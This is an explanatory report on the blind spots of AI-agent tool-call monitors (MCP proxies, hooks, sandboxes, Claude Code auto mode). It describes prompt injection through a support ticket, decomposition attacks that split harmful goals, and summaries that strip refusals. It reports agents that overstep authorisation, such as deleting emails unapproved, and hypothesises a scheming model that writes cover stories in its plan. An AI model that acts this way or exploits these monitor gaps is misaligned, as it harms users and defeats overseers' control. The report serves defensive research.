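# Why monitors that check only tool calls can miss harmful intent in AI agents

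## What a tool-call monitor can see

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in repeated steps, choosing tools and reading their results. The tools are programs that do things like search a database, send an email or run a command on a computer. To use one, the agent issues a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, such as a search term or a file path. Tool calls are how the model's text causes changes in the world, so many developers check them with a tool-call monitor, a program or model that allows, blocks or flags each call before it runs. Some monitors apply fixed rules, such as a ban on deleting files outside one folder. Others use a language model to evaluate each call.

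Such monitors have begun to replace a person's approval of each step. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier allows or blocks tool calls. This mode became the default for new sessions in most Claude Code plans on August 14, 2026, according to Willison (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

A tool call comes at the end of a longer process. Someone makes a request, the model reasons about it and chooses steps, and it may hand one of those steps to a second model. By the time a call appears, a harmful instruction may look like ordinary office work. Researchers and developers disagree about whether a monitor should check the action alone, the agent's reasoning, the fit between the action and the user's request, or the whole sequence of actions. Much of the disagreement depends on which text exists at each stage and who can read it.

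### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works, and other agents work in much the same way. The agent software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends this text, called the prompt, to the model. The model may first write some reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it produces either a final answer or a tool call. For a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends everything to the model again. The loop continues until the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

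According to Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, the model only produces structured text, and an interpreter (an ordinary, deterministic program inside the agent software) reads that text and contacts the tool. A tool-call monitor acts after the model has written a request but before the interpreter carries it out.

Some agents pick each next step without writing down a plan. Codex has a built-in tool for recording and updating a plan, so its plan appears as a separate tool call. Other systems have a separate planner, which can be a model or a stage of a model's work, that turns the request into steps. An orchestrator may then divide the task among sub-agents, each of which runs its own loop on its part.

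Delegation leaves a monitor with much less text to read. A Claude Code sub-agent normally starts without the parent's conversation, although a "fork" copies the conversation so far. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's documentation, the parent passes down only the prompt it writes for the sub-agent and gets back only the sub-agent's final message. This lets a sub-agent read dozens of files without filling up the main conversation. But if the parent leaves the reason for a task out of the prompt, a monitor that reads only the sub-agent's conversation won't find it. Anthropic's auto mode runs an extra check at each handover, and researchers have tested how delegation affects monitoring.

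Long tasks also lose text because Codex replaces a conversation that passes a set length with a shorter list of items that represents it. Part of that list is encrypted.

### The Model Context Protocol and its proxies

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. The protocol has three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application the user works in, and it holds the conversation and coordinates the model. The server offers tools. The host creates clients, each of which connects it to exactly one server.

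The sample tool call in the announcement contains the tool's name ("search"), one argument ("otters"), the protocol version, and the name and version of the application that sent it. It does not record who wanted the information or why.

The protocol's designers intended that. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers; the full history stays with the host. This is sensible for privacy, since a weather service doesn't need the rest of what a user has typed, but it also limits monitoring. A proxy, also called a gateway, carries traffic between agent and tools and can inspect it. It handles what the host and server send each other, so a rule that keeps the conversation from the server normally keeps it from the proxy as well.

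The security firm Trail of Bits acknowledged this limit in its own product, mcp-context-protector. *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) announced the product, a proxy that blocks a new server until the user has reviewed its tool descriptions, blocks any tool whose description later changes, and can scan tool results for planted instructions. In the same post, the firm says that the proxy "does not have full access to the conversation history" and so cannot use it to decide whether a call is safe or matches what the user wanted. It contrasts the proxy with AlignmentCheck, a component of Meta's LlamaFirewall that reads an agent's entire message history for signs that the agent has strayed from the user's objectives. Trail of Bits had earlier shown that a malicious server can obtain a user's conversation, and the proxy could in principle do the same, but the firm declined to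 build a security control that works by breaching another one. It advises anyone who needs to audit the full chain of thought to build the check into the agent application.

A company that controls both the agent software and the proxy could pass the user's request to the proxy by copying it into the MCP request field for extra metadata. But this would require modifying the agent software, which a proxy is meant to make unnecessary.

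Proxies also differ in how much of a call they read. *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026), an individual's draft for an internet standard, distinguishes seven modes, which a single product may combine.

| Mode | Where it sits | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | On the client's side | Nothing; it forwards messages without inspecting their content |
| Forward | On the client's side, openly configured there | Full messages, often for many servers |
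| Reverse | On the server's side; the client takes it for the server | Full messages for that operator's servers |
| Transparent | In the network, unknown to the client | Level 1: headers only. Level 2: full messages |
| Sidecar | Beside a single server | Full messages for that server alone |
| Federation | In front of other proxies | Full messages that pass through the chain |
| Conversion | In front of a service that does not use MCP | Full messages, which it translates |

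Since July 2026, the headers of an MCP request sent over the web must include the tool's name. A level 1 transparent proxy can therefore detect that an agent used an upload tool, but not which file it sent or where. If the proxy forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it, it cannot read even the headers. It also cannot intercept messages to a server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates through a local pipe, because those messages don't cross the network. Gaikwad surveyed twelve MCP intermediaries in early 2026 and found no two that a company could swap without changing its configuration, so someone who knows only that a company has "an MCP gateway" knows little about what it monitors.

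The July 2026 revision also made the protocol stateless. Each request now stands alone, without the session identifier that used to accompany a series of requests. This makes servers easier to run at scale, but it removes a ready-made way for a proxy to connect one call with another. A server can instead issue a reference that the model passes back as an argument in later calls, and Gaikwad's draft would require proxies to pass along tracing identifiers, but somebody has to set these up. Two months before the revision, guidance from the US National Security Agency, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), had already warned that many implementations keep minimal logs or none. It also described "unverified task propagation", in which servers or agents pass tasks to one another without checking their origin, scope or intent.

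### Monitors inside the agent, around the tool and at the provider

A developer who wants the monitor to see the conversation can run it inside the agent software. Claude Code supports hooks, which are small programs or model prompts that run at fixed points in the agent's loop, including when the user submits a message and before and after each tool call. Before a call, the hook receives the tool's name and arguments and can deny the call. According to Anthropic's reference page, the same hooks run for MCP tools and inside sub-agents, where they also receive the sub-agent's identifier. A hook's documented input includes the path to a file containing the conversation, so the hook can look up the request that led to a call.

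Whoever writes a tool-call monitor decides whether it reads the conversation. Anthropic's worked example is a script that checks for one dangerous deletion command and never reads the conversation. A monitor's position limits what it can read, and many monitors read far less than they could.

Even a monitor running inside the agent software may be unable to read the model's full reasoning. OpenAI's servers send Codex a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block. Codex returns the block with its next request, and the servers can decrypt it, but a monitor on the user's machine can read only the summary.

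A sandbox is a restricted environment around a running tool. It intercepts effects such as file writes and network connections just before they occur, when the actual file path or address is known, so it can reveal effects that the tool call omits. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool whose description mentions only writing a file, but whose code also reports the file's size to a metrics service. A tool-call monitor would see only the request to write a file. The sandbox would intercept both effects but would have no information about why the agent wanted the file. A sandbox may also cover only some tools. The one in Codex applies only to Codex's own tool for running commands, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

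The model provider, the company that runs the model, sees the most text. Codex resends the conversation with every request, so OpenAI receives the user's messages along with earlier calls and results, and its servers generate the reasoning. But the provider knows what a tool did only from the text the tool returned. Sub-agents also make their own requests, so one task can reach the provider as several conversations that somebody must piece together. For customers who have opted out of data retention, OpenAI keeps a decryption key but not the data, so it has to run any check while it is handling the request.

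| Position | User messages | Reasoning | Plan | Tool calls | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network proxy on MCP | Normally no | No | No | Yes, for the servers behind it; some modes read only headers | Yes, from the same servers, if it reads full messages |
| Hook inside the agent software | Yes | Only what the software receives, which may be a summary | Yes, if the agent writes one down | Yes, including those of sub-agents | Yes |
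| Sandbox boundary | No | No | No | Only their effects, such as file writes and connections | Only data that crosses the boundary |
| Model provider | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model writes one down | Yes, as the model requests them | Yes, as text in the next request |

### An invented case: the support ticket

Suppose a software company runs an agent on its support desk. The agent can read tickets, export customer records and upload files to shared folders, some of which belong to other firms. A support manager asks it to resolve what it can of the open tickets. One ticket contains a complaint about an invoice, below which the sender has planted a request to send the company's customer records to a folder outside the company. This is a prompt injection, an instruction in content the agent reads, which the agent may follow as if the user had given it.

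The agent follows the ticket's instructions, but its planner describes the task as a routine reconciliation with a partner that needs the current customer file, rather than copying the ticket's wording. Any such restatement of an instruction before the tool call is a rewriting, and it need not be intended to hide anything. Planners condense what they read, and a request to send records to another firm naturally condenses into ordinary business language. The orchestrator then exports the records itself and asks a sub-agent only to upload the file.

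| Stage | The text at that stage | What that text alone gives away |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Work through the open tickets and resolve what you can | Nothing about partners or customer records |
| Ticket, as a tool result | An invoice complaint, then a request to send customer records outside the company | An outsider is asking for the records |
| Plan | Partner reconciliation: prepare the customer file and share it | A routine exchange of data, with no mention of the ticket |
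| Export call | Customer database, all active accounts, save to a file | A large export |
| Sub-agent's instruction | Upload the reconciliation file to the partner folder | A file transfer |
| Upload call | Upload tool, file name, destination folder | A file transfer and its exact destination |
| Final message | Tickets resolved, partner reconciliation complete | Nothing amiss |

A monitor that checks only the upload call sees the tool, the file name and the destination folder. If the company keeps a list of approved destinations and this folder isn't on it, a simple rule can block the transfer without inferring anyone's intent. Harmful transfers are harder to detect when the company sends customer files to outside folders every month and new partners join so often that nobody keeps the list current. A genuine reconciliation would then produce a call of the same form.

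A proxy in front of only the upload server receives the upload call and nothing else. A proxy in front of every server also carried the ticket a few minutes earlier, and a scanner for planted instructions might have caught it then. But when the upload comes through, the proxy has neither the manager's request nor the plan, so it can't use them to link the upload to the ticket. A hook could make that link, but Claude Code stores sub-agents' transcripts in separate files, so the hook's author would have to combine the sub-agent's short conversation with the parent's, which contains the ticket. The provider received all of this text, divided between the two conversations.

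### Four sources of a harmful action

The agent could make the same upload, with the same file and folder, without any planted text. The support manager might be a malicious user who is about to join a competitor and wants the customer list. Any evidence would then be in what the manager typed, and comparing the agent's actions with the manager's request would not reveal the problem, because the agent is doing what the manager asked. In the prompt injection, the manager's request is innocent and the evidence is in a tool result.

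A third possibility is an overeager action, which the agent takes to help the user but which goes beyond what the user authorised. Suppose the ticket comes from a real partner who mentions that this month's figures are late, and the agent finds the partner's folder and sends the customer file unasked. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that uses a credential it happened to find, and notes that such behaviour is hard to catch because there is no hostile reasoning. The ticket and the reasoning may both look friendly, so the only way to detect the fault is to compare the action with what the manager asked for.

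Anthropic lists honest mistakes separately, but the two categories are hard to tell apart. Adam and colleagues observed one such case with the model Claude 4.5 Haiku. A user asked the agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and then to publish the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The file contained a private access key, so publishing the project leaked it, even though each tool call was an ordinary response to an ordinary request.

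The last source of harmful intent is a model with its own aims, which neither the user nor the developer gave it. The manager's request and the ticket would both be harmless, and any evidence would be in the model's reasoning or in the pattern of its actions over time. Such a model would also have a motive to write "partner reconciliation" in its plan as a cover story, whereas in the injected version the phrase came from ordinary summarising.

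## How planning and delegation hide a harmful purpose

In the support-ticket case, an outsider's request for customer records turned into a routine "partner reconciliation", and then into an order to upload one file. Agents lose information like this in the ordinary course of rewriting instructions, splitting a task into steps, and handing some of the steps to other agents. Developers build agents this way because short instructions take little compute to process and small steps are easier to get right. A harmful purpose can drop out of the text even if nobody wants to deceive anyone and every component works as its developer intended.

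### Rewriting drops the source and the purpose

An instruction normally comes with information about who wrote it, where the agent found it and what it is for. When a planner turns the instruction into a step, it keeps what the next stage needs, mainly the action, its target and the destination. The shortened instruction works just as well, but it omits who asked and why, which might have made a reader stop.

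An agent can lose the record of where an instruction or value came from, which the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls "provenance loss". The content may survive, but a later component can no longer determine whether it came from the agent's surroundings, a user's preference, the model's own inference or an authorised policy. According to the survey, checking the final wording cannot recover a source that earlier steps discarded. Even a more intelligent monitor couldn't recover it, because the information isn't in its input.

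Agents without a separate planner also rewrite their instructions when their software shortens a long conversation, as Codex does. In this step, called compaction, a model usually writes a summary and the agent continues from it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what these summaries leave out. In one benchmark, an agent had to rebuild an existing program without copying the original, using the internet or deriving its code from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In recorded sessions between real users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

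This happens partly because an agent can reread its files to find out what it has built, whereas a rule that the user typed may exist only in the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on performance tests whether the software summarised early or late within the range that Salle and colleagues tried, so a developer who looked only at scores wouldn't notice that the rules had been lost.

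*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complied at first. A summary then omitted that condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so when the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. A monitor that compared those deletions with the summary would have found that they matched.

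Some agents also save notes for later tasks, and a note can remain after any record of its source is gone. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how text from a web page or email can enter an agent's memory in one task and appear in the next as the user's own history or preference. The rewritten note may contain no suspicious wording, but it now carries more authority than the page or email it came from.

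### Splitting leaves steps that look harmless

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines the deliberate kind of splitting, which it calls a decomposition attack. A user divides a harmful goal *h* into requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that together are enough to achieve *h*, though no single *q*ᵢ is. Apart from the harmfulness of *h*, this also describes ordinary planning, in which a planner divides a goal into steps, none of which achieves it alone.

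The same steps can serve different goals. Exporting a table, compressing the file and uploading it to a server could be a nightly backup or a theft. Someone who reads only the compression command cannot tell which.

Splitting also spreads the evidence over time. For each harmful task in their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of conversation that began when the agent first committed to anything harmful and ended with the tool call that completed the goal. The median stretch was ten messages for split tasks and two for prompt injections. In one split task, 43 messages separated the agent's commitment to send a fraudulent email from the call that sent out the stolen passwords.

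### Delegation makes an order look like a user's request

A language model reads a conversation as a series of messages, each labeled as the developer's standing instructions, a user's message, the model's own reply or a tool result. Developers train models to follow a user's reasonable requests and to treat tool results as information. When an orchestrator delegates a step to a sub-agent, its text normally takes the place of the user's request. If the orchestrator got the instruction from an email, an outsider's words that arrived as a tool result now have the authority of a user's request.

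Summaries can cause the same change within a single agent. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, uses a standard prompt that asks the model to write a handoff summary for "another agent that will resume the original task". The software keeps the original task but inserts the summary as a new user message. Facts the agent took from tool results can therefore reappear labeled as user input. This is a routine way to help the agent continue its work.

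Delegation can also undermine a monitor that compares actions with the user's request. If the monitor sees only the sub-agent's conversation, it may treat the orchestrator's order as the user's request, and the sub-agent's action will match that order exactly. This is one reason to add a check when the orchestrator hands the task to the sub-agent.

### What rewriting does to refusals

Models often refuse dangerous tasks, so researchers can test whether planning removes the information that a refusal depends on. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) does this with OS-BLIND, 300 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. Every user instruction is harmless, and the danger comes from what the agent encounters or does while following it. For example, a link may lead to a fake login page, or a document the user wants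 to forward may contain passwords. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent took the harmful action in at least one of three runs.

Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an attack success rate of 73.0% when working alone and 92.7% when operating the screen in CoAct-1, a system in which an orchestrator writes the subtasks. The orchestrator in that version was OpenAI's GPT-5, so the planning model changed as well as the structure. But with Claude 4.5 Sonnet in both roles, the overall rate was still about 90.7%, calculated from the results for the separate categories.

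The team could also take up to 25 steps on the screen, against 15 for Claude alone, which gave it more room to finish a harmful action. But the extra steps cannot explain the whole difference, because refusals also fell. Claude alone refused about a quarter of the tasks in all three runs, while the team with GPT-5 refused fewer than 2%. Nearly all of the team's refusals came from the orchestrator before it had delegated anything, so Claude almost never refused when it worked at the screen as part of the team.

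Ding and colleagues then tested whether the subtasks were responsible. They chose 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had consistently refused at the first step when it worked alone, but that the team had failed to refuse in all three runs. They gave these tasks to Claude again, with three kinds of input:

- With the original instruction, the attack success rate was 27.9%. It wasn't zero because the model's refusals vary from run to run.
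- With all of the orchestrator's subtasks joined into one sequence in place of the instruction, the rate was 79.1%.
- For the last version, the researchers showed the model the first screenshot and the joined subtasks, and asked it to infer what the user wanted and write a new high-level instruction. With that instruction, the rate was 86.1%.

The subtasks removed context that had helped the model recognise danger on the screen. They could not have hidden a malicious user request, because the user's original instructions were harmless. In one example, Claude received the user's instruction, identified an email as a phishing attempt and refused to run the attached script. When it received the subtasks for the same job, it downloaded and ran the script.

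The joined sequence also separates the effect of rewriting from the effect of dividing work among agents. A single model that saw every subtask still took the harmful action in most cases. This is a problem for a monitor that tries to infer the user's purpose from the instructions sent to sub-agents. Claude inferred a purpose from them, but its version of the instruction prompted refusals no more often than the subtasks had, so it was missing something that the original request contained.

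Ding and colleagues picked the 43 tasks because Claude alone and the team had behaved differently on them, so they are not a fair sample of the 300. The test shows that rewriting can remove a refusal, but the rise from 27.9% to 79.1% does not estimate how often this happens. Only one model attempted the reconstruction, and a stronger one might do better.

A further test suggests that splitting a task into small pieces can hide danger from the planner too. Ding and colleagues took 80 tasks that had produced unsafe outcomes and varied the size of the subtasks that the planner, GPT-5, could delegate. It refused 5 of the 80 tasks when each subtask was limited to either two or five on-screen steps, 7 when the limit was ten, and 15, still fewer than one in five, when it had to delegate the whole task as one subtask of up to twenty steps. Writing one instruction for the whole task forced GPT-5 to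 spell out the risky sequence, and sometimes it then replaced the plan with a safe one, such as reporting a phishing email instead of following its link.

### Finding where a team could have stopped

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeAgents, a framework for testing which component of a team of agents had a chance to stop a harmful task. An attack success rate for the whole team doesn't show this. SafeAgents runs different agent systems on the same harmful tasks, and a measure called DHARMA sorts the runs by which component objected and what happened next.

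A judge model, GPT-4.1, reads the record of each run, starting with the planner. If the planner refused or gave a warning, the judge checks whether the run stopped or the other components continued. If the planner produced a plan without objecting, the judge checks whether a sub-agent objected and whether this stopped the task. If no component objected and the system went ahead, DHARMA classifies the run as "unmitigated execution". Separate categories cover technical errors and runs that continued after the planner failed to produce a valid plan.

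The main results come from agents that used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the differences between systems are more useful than the percentages, which are weak evidence about current models. Arora and colleagues ran Microsoft's Magentic-One on SafeArena, a benchmark of harmful tasks on copies of real websites. Magentic-One's orchestrator gives a sub-agent a single action at a time, such as opening a website or clicking a button. In 66.37% of runs, no component objected. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the narrow instructions and to the orchestrator following a finished plan without reconsidering whether the goal is harmful. In a system built with another framework, LangGraph, sub-agents could take several actions in a row. The planner in that system stopped 52.40% of runs, and 30.40% went ahead without any objection.

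A run without an objection does not always end in harm, because agents also fail at harmful tasks. Magentic-One fully completed 33.6% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 46% for a single agent. It also refused more often, in 30% of runs compared with 20%, counting both immediate and later refusals. The 66.37% figure therefore measures how often no component objected to a harmful task, but it isn't evidence that delegation made the agents more harmful on this benchmark.

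Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Magentic-One completed more harmful tasks than the single agent when tested on running harmful code (83.7% against 62.5%) and when attackers added malicious instructions to a harmless prompt (92.5% against 81.5%). It completed far fewer on AgentHarm, which consists of openly harmful requests (29% against 57.3%).

Sometimes a component detected the problem but did not pass the warning on. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator detected the malicious intent in the plan, but the sub-agent received only its own step and carried it out. A monitor attached to that sub-agent would have missed the orchestrator's warning.

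### Setups in which delegation does not raise the risk

Whether delegation makes a system less safe depends on what each agent receives. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 arrangements of agents on browser, desktop and coding tasks. The tasks came from a malicious user and had the same wording in every arrangement. The table gives some of GPT-4o's results on 100 harmful and 42 ordinary browser tasks. A specialist is an agent with only some of the tools, such as one that can click but not type.

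| Arrangement | Refused at the planning stage | Harmful tasks completed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 10% | 92.9% |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 94% | 5% | 83.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 40% | 38% | 95.2% |
| Orchestrator and three specialists | 43% | 27% | 97.6% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 45% | 31% | 97.6% |
| Chain of four specialists, each receiving the previous one's output | 53% | 16% | 95.2% |
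| Mesh of four specialists, who communicate directly | 78% | 7% | 81.0% |

When the orchestrator handed the whole plan to one executor, the rate of completed harm halved because the orchestrator refused more requests before delegating. The rate rose when the orchestrator divided the work among specialists. In the mesh, where each agent could see the full task, the rate was lower than for a single agent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that agents that see the goal can recognise harm themselves, whereas specialists under an orchestrator receive only isolated instructions.

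The teams of specialists under an orchestrator also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the single agent, so a developer who tested only for useful work would probably choose one of the riskiest arrangements in the table.

The ranking doesn't hold for other kinds of work. On coding tasks, a single GPT-4o agent completed 9.4% of harmful requests, and every team with private memory completed more. The chain, which passed work from design to coding, review and testing, completed the most, at 42.5%. The researchers think this familiar order made a harmful request look like a normal specification to the later agents.

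Giving agents more of the record didn't reliably help either. In the browser tests with an orchestrator and four specialists, Hagag and colleagues gave every agent the complete history of actions, observations and reasoning. The share of harmful tasks the agents completed rose from 31% to 33%. Missing context alone doesn't easily explain this result. An agent may have the relevant text and still concentrate on its own assignment.

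The choice of model also matters a great deal. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks under every division of roles. Strong safety training can evidently make up for seeing only part of a task in some settings. On desktop tasks, however, simple delegation made even strong models more vulnerable.

### When nobody checks the whole

In some teams, the harm comes from a missing check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied cooperative agents with no malicious user and no planted instructions. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose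 a balance between them. The study compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, each working on one part of the program.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that balanced misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so more capable models did not do worse in general.

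Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, social psychology's term for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was harming patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across the five models, the single agent had an estimated advantage of 24 points, which shrank to about 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association and does not prove cause. For the recommender, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

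Each coder acted reasonably individually, since developers train agents to follow their assignments and not to interfere with other people's work. Reviews and group chats did not reliably fix the safety problem. The most reliable solution was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole program and have the project manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

This kind of failure would be very hard to catch by checking tool calls. Each call in such a project may be ordinary programming, and if no agent runs a test, a monitor that reviews calls one at a time has no call to flag.

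### From agents that refuse to monitors that flag

The experiments on teams of agents mostly measured whether the agents refused or completed harmful tasks, though Srinivasan and colleagues measured how teams balanced safety against cost. None of them put a separate tool-call monitor on a team. Hagag and colleagues say they did not evaluate monitor agents, and Ding and colleagues tested one monitoring system, MirrorGuard, only on single agents. Applying these results to tool-call monitors is therefore an inference, based on the fact that a monitor attached to a sub-agent reads much the same fragment of the task as the sub-agent does.

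The inference could be wrong in either direction. A monitor may notice harm that an agent working on a task would miss, because its developer can instruct it to look only for harm. But a monitor that reads only the tool call has less information than the sub-agent, which received at least an instruction and perhaps a screenshot.

A few experiments tested monitors directly. According to *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026), monitors that checked fragments separately missed harm that formed only when the fragments were combined. A stronger classifier did not help unless the monitor could also observe more. Pramod and colleagues had better results with split tasks. Their monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless conversations and 0.5 is guessing. But all of their monitors were poor at flagging the harm while it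 was happening. The agent's messages in that benchmark also usually included some reasoning alongside the tool calls, and many tool-call monitors would not receive that reasoning.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested how rewriting a note affects a monitor's decisions. Each monitor had to approve or refuse an action after reading a short note from another component. Forty of the actions, such as giving a contractor access to an internal dashboard, were risky and would have been legitimate only with verified authorisation. Hu compared several versions of the note, including one that reported a planner's claim that the action was authorised and marked the claim as unverified, and one that stated only that the action was authorised. When the note omitted the attribution and the mark, approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B and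 from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some of the other monitors approved most of the risky actions even when the claim was marked as unverified.

Ordinary components removed this information even without an attacker. Five summarisers lost the unverified status in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and components that compress notes for an agent's memory lost it in 36% to 90%. Hu then placed a summariser and a memory component in front of three monitors, and approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%. With a more faithful summariser, approval was still 43% to 48%.

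With the unverified mark in place, the monitors also rejected between 47% and 100% of safe requests, so much of its effect was to make them more likely to reject any request. An explicit instruction to distrust unverified claims helped some monitors, but others kept approving risky actions or began to refuse legitimate ones. Most of the monitors were small models with at most 14 billion parameters, and Hu wrote the test cases by hand, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier model that reads the full conversation. Hu recommends that agent software store the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, so that the status doesn't depend on the wording of the next summary.

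## The case for judging actions and ignoring explanations

Some developers think a monitor should check what an agent is about to do and whether anyone gave it permission, and should disregard whatever the agent has written about why. They draw this lesson from cases like the support-ticket one, even though that case might seem to prove that a monitor has to know an agent's reasons.

Supporters of judging only actions point out that an agent leaks a customer list when it runs a tool, not when it reasons about doing so. A check at that point works the same way whether the cause is a planted instruction, an overeager agent, an honest mistake or a model with its own aims, so nobody has to work out which is to blame. If the company never agreed to share its customer records with another firm, uploading them there is wrong whatever prompted it.

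Explanations can also make a monitor's decisions worse. The agent that proposes an action also writes the justification, so if the agent is mistaken about its permissions, the justification will repeat the mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) notes that an agent might write that the user implicitly approved the action earlier, or that the target definitely belongs to the agent. A monitor that reads such a claim may treat it as true. If a planted instruction has misled the agent, the agent's text may also pass the attacker's framing to the monitor.

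Reading an agent's reasoning helps little with overeager actions, because the agent takes them in good faith. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) classifies these actions as authorisation failures, separate from prompt injection and lack of skill. Its benchmark gives coding agents harmless requests and counts how often they do more than the user asked, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped 17.1% of the time on the same scenarios without that statement.

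A monitor that judges actions still needs some context, because whether an action is allowed depends on who asked for what. It usually reads the user's messages but not the agent's own explanations.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, the system that replaced step-by-step approval in Claude Code, is the most fully documented example. One layer checks what the agent reads and another checks what it does. In the first layer, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans tool results, such as files and web pages, before they reach the agent. If a result looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request. The agent still receives the text, so this layer works only if the agent follows the warning.

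In the second layer, Claude Code sorts tool calls into three tiers. The first contains calls that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, and calls that the user's rules allow. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder, which run without review because a developer can inspect and undo them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system), web requests, external tools and the creation of sub-agents. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends any user rules broad enough to allow almost any code to run.

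The classifier is a language model that judges each call in up to two stages. In the first stage, it answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, it reads the same text again and is told to reason carefully before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely necessary.

In the March 2026 design, the classifier read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removed the agent's messages, its descriptions of its calls and all tool results, so the agent couldn't sway the classifier with an excuse and instructions planted in tool results couldn't reach it directly. Anthropic chose this combination after comparing it with versions that included more or less text.

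The classifier's instructions tell it to judge what a call will actually do. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. It checks the action against more than twenty rules covering actions such as leaking data, disabling security logs and changing other people's work. It then looks for exceptions and considers whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

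When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to do the job, so a wrong block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

An orchestrator's instruction looks like a user's request once it is inside a sub-agent, so auto mode runs the classifier before the sub-agent starts. At that point the classifier can still compare the instruction with what the user said and refuse the delegation. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions as they come up. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews the whole series of actions in case the sub-agent was misled by something it read. This last check only adds a warning to the results, after the actions have happened.

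According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, the classifier now reviews messages between agents, reads the project's standing instructions, and runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6. Before a command that could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The agent can't slant this information, because the software collects it directly. A monitor can thus get more information about the agent's environment without reading the agent's explanations.

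The classifier also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push" (do not send code changes to the shared repository). But it rereads the conversation for each decision, so it can miss a limit that was removed when the software shortened a long session, as the email agent lost the instruction to wait. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

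### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026. A false positive is a harmless call that the classifier blocks.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out without permission | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

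The second stage can only release calls that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false positives but adds misses. Judging by these figures, it released about 95% of the false positives and about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

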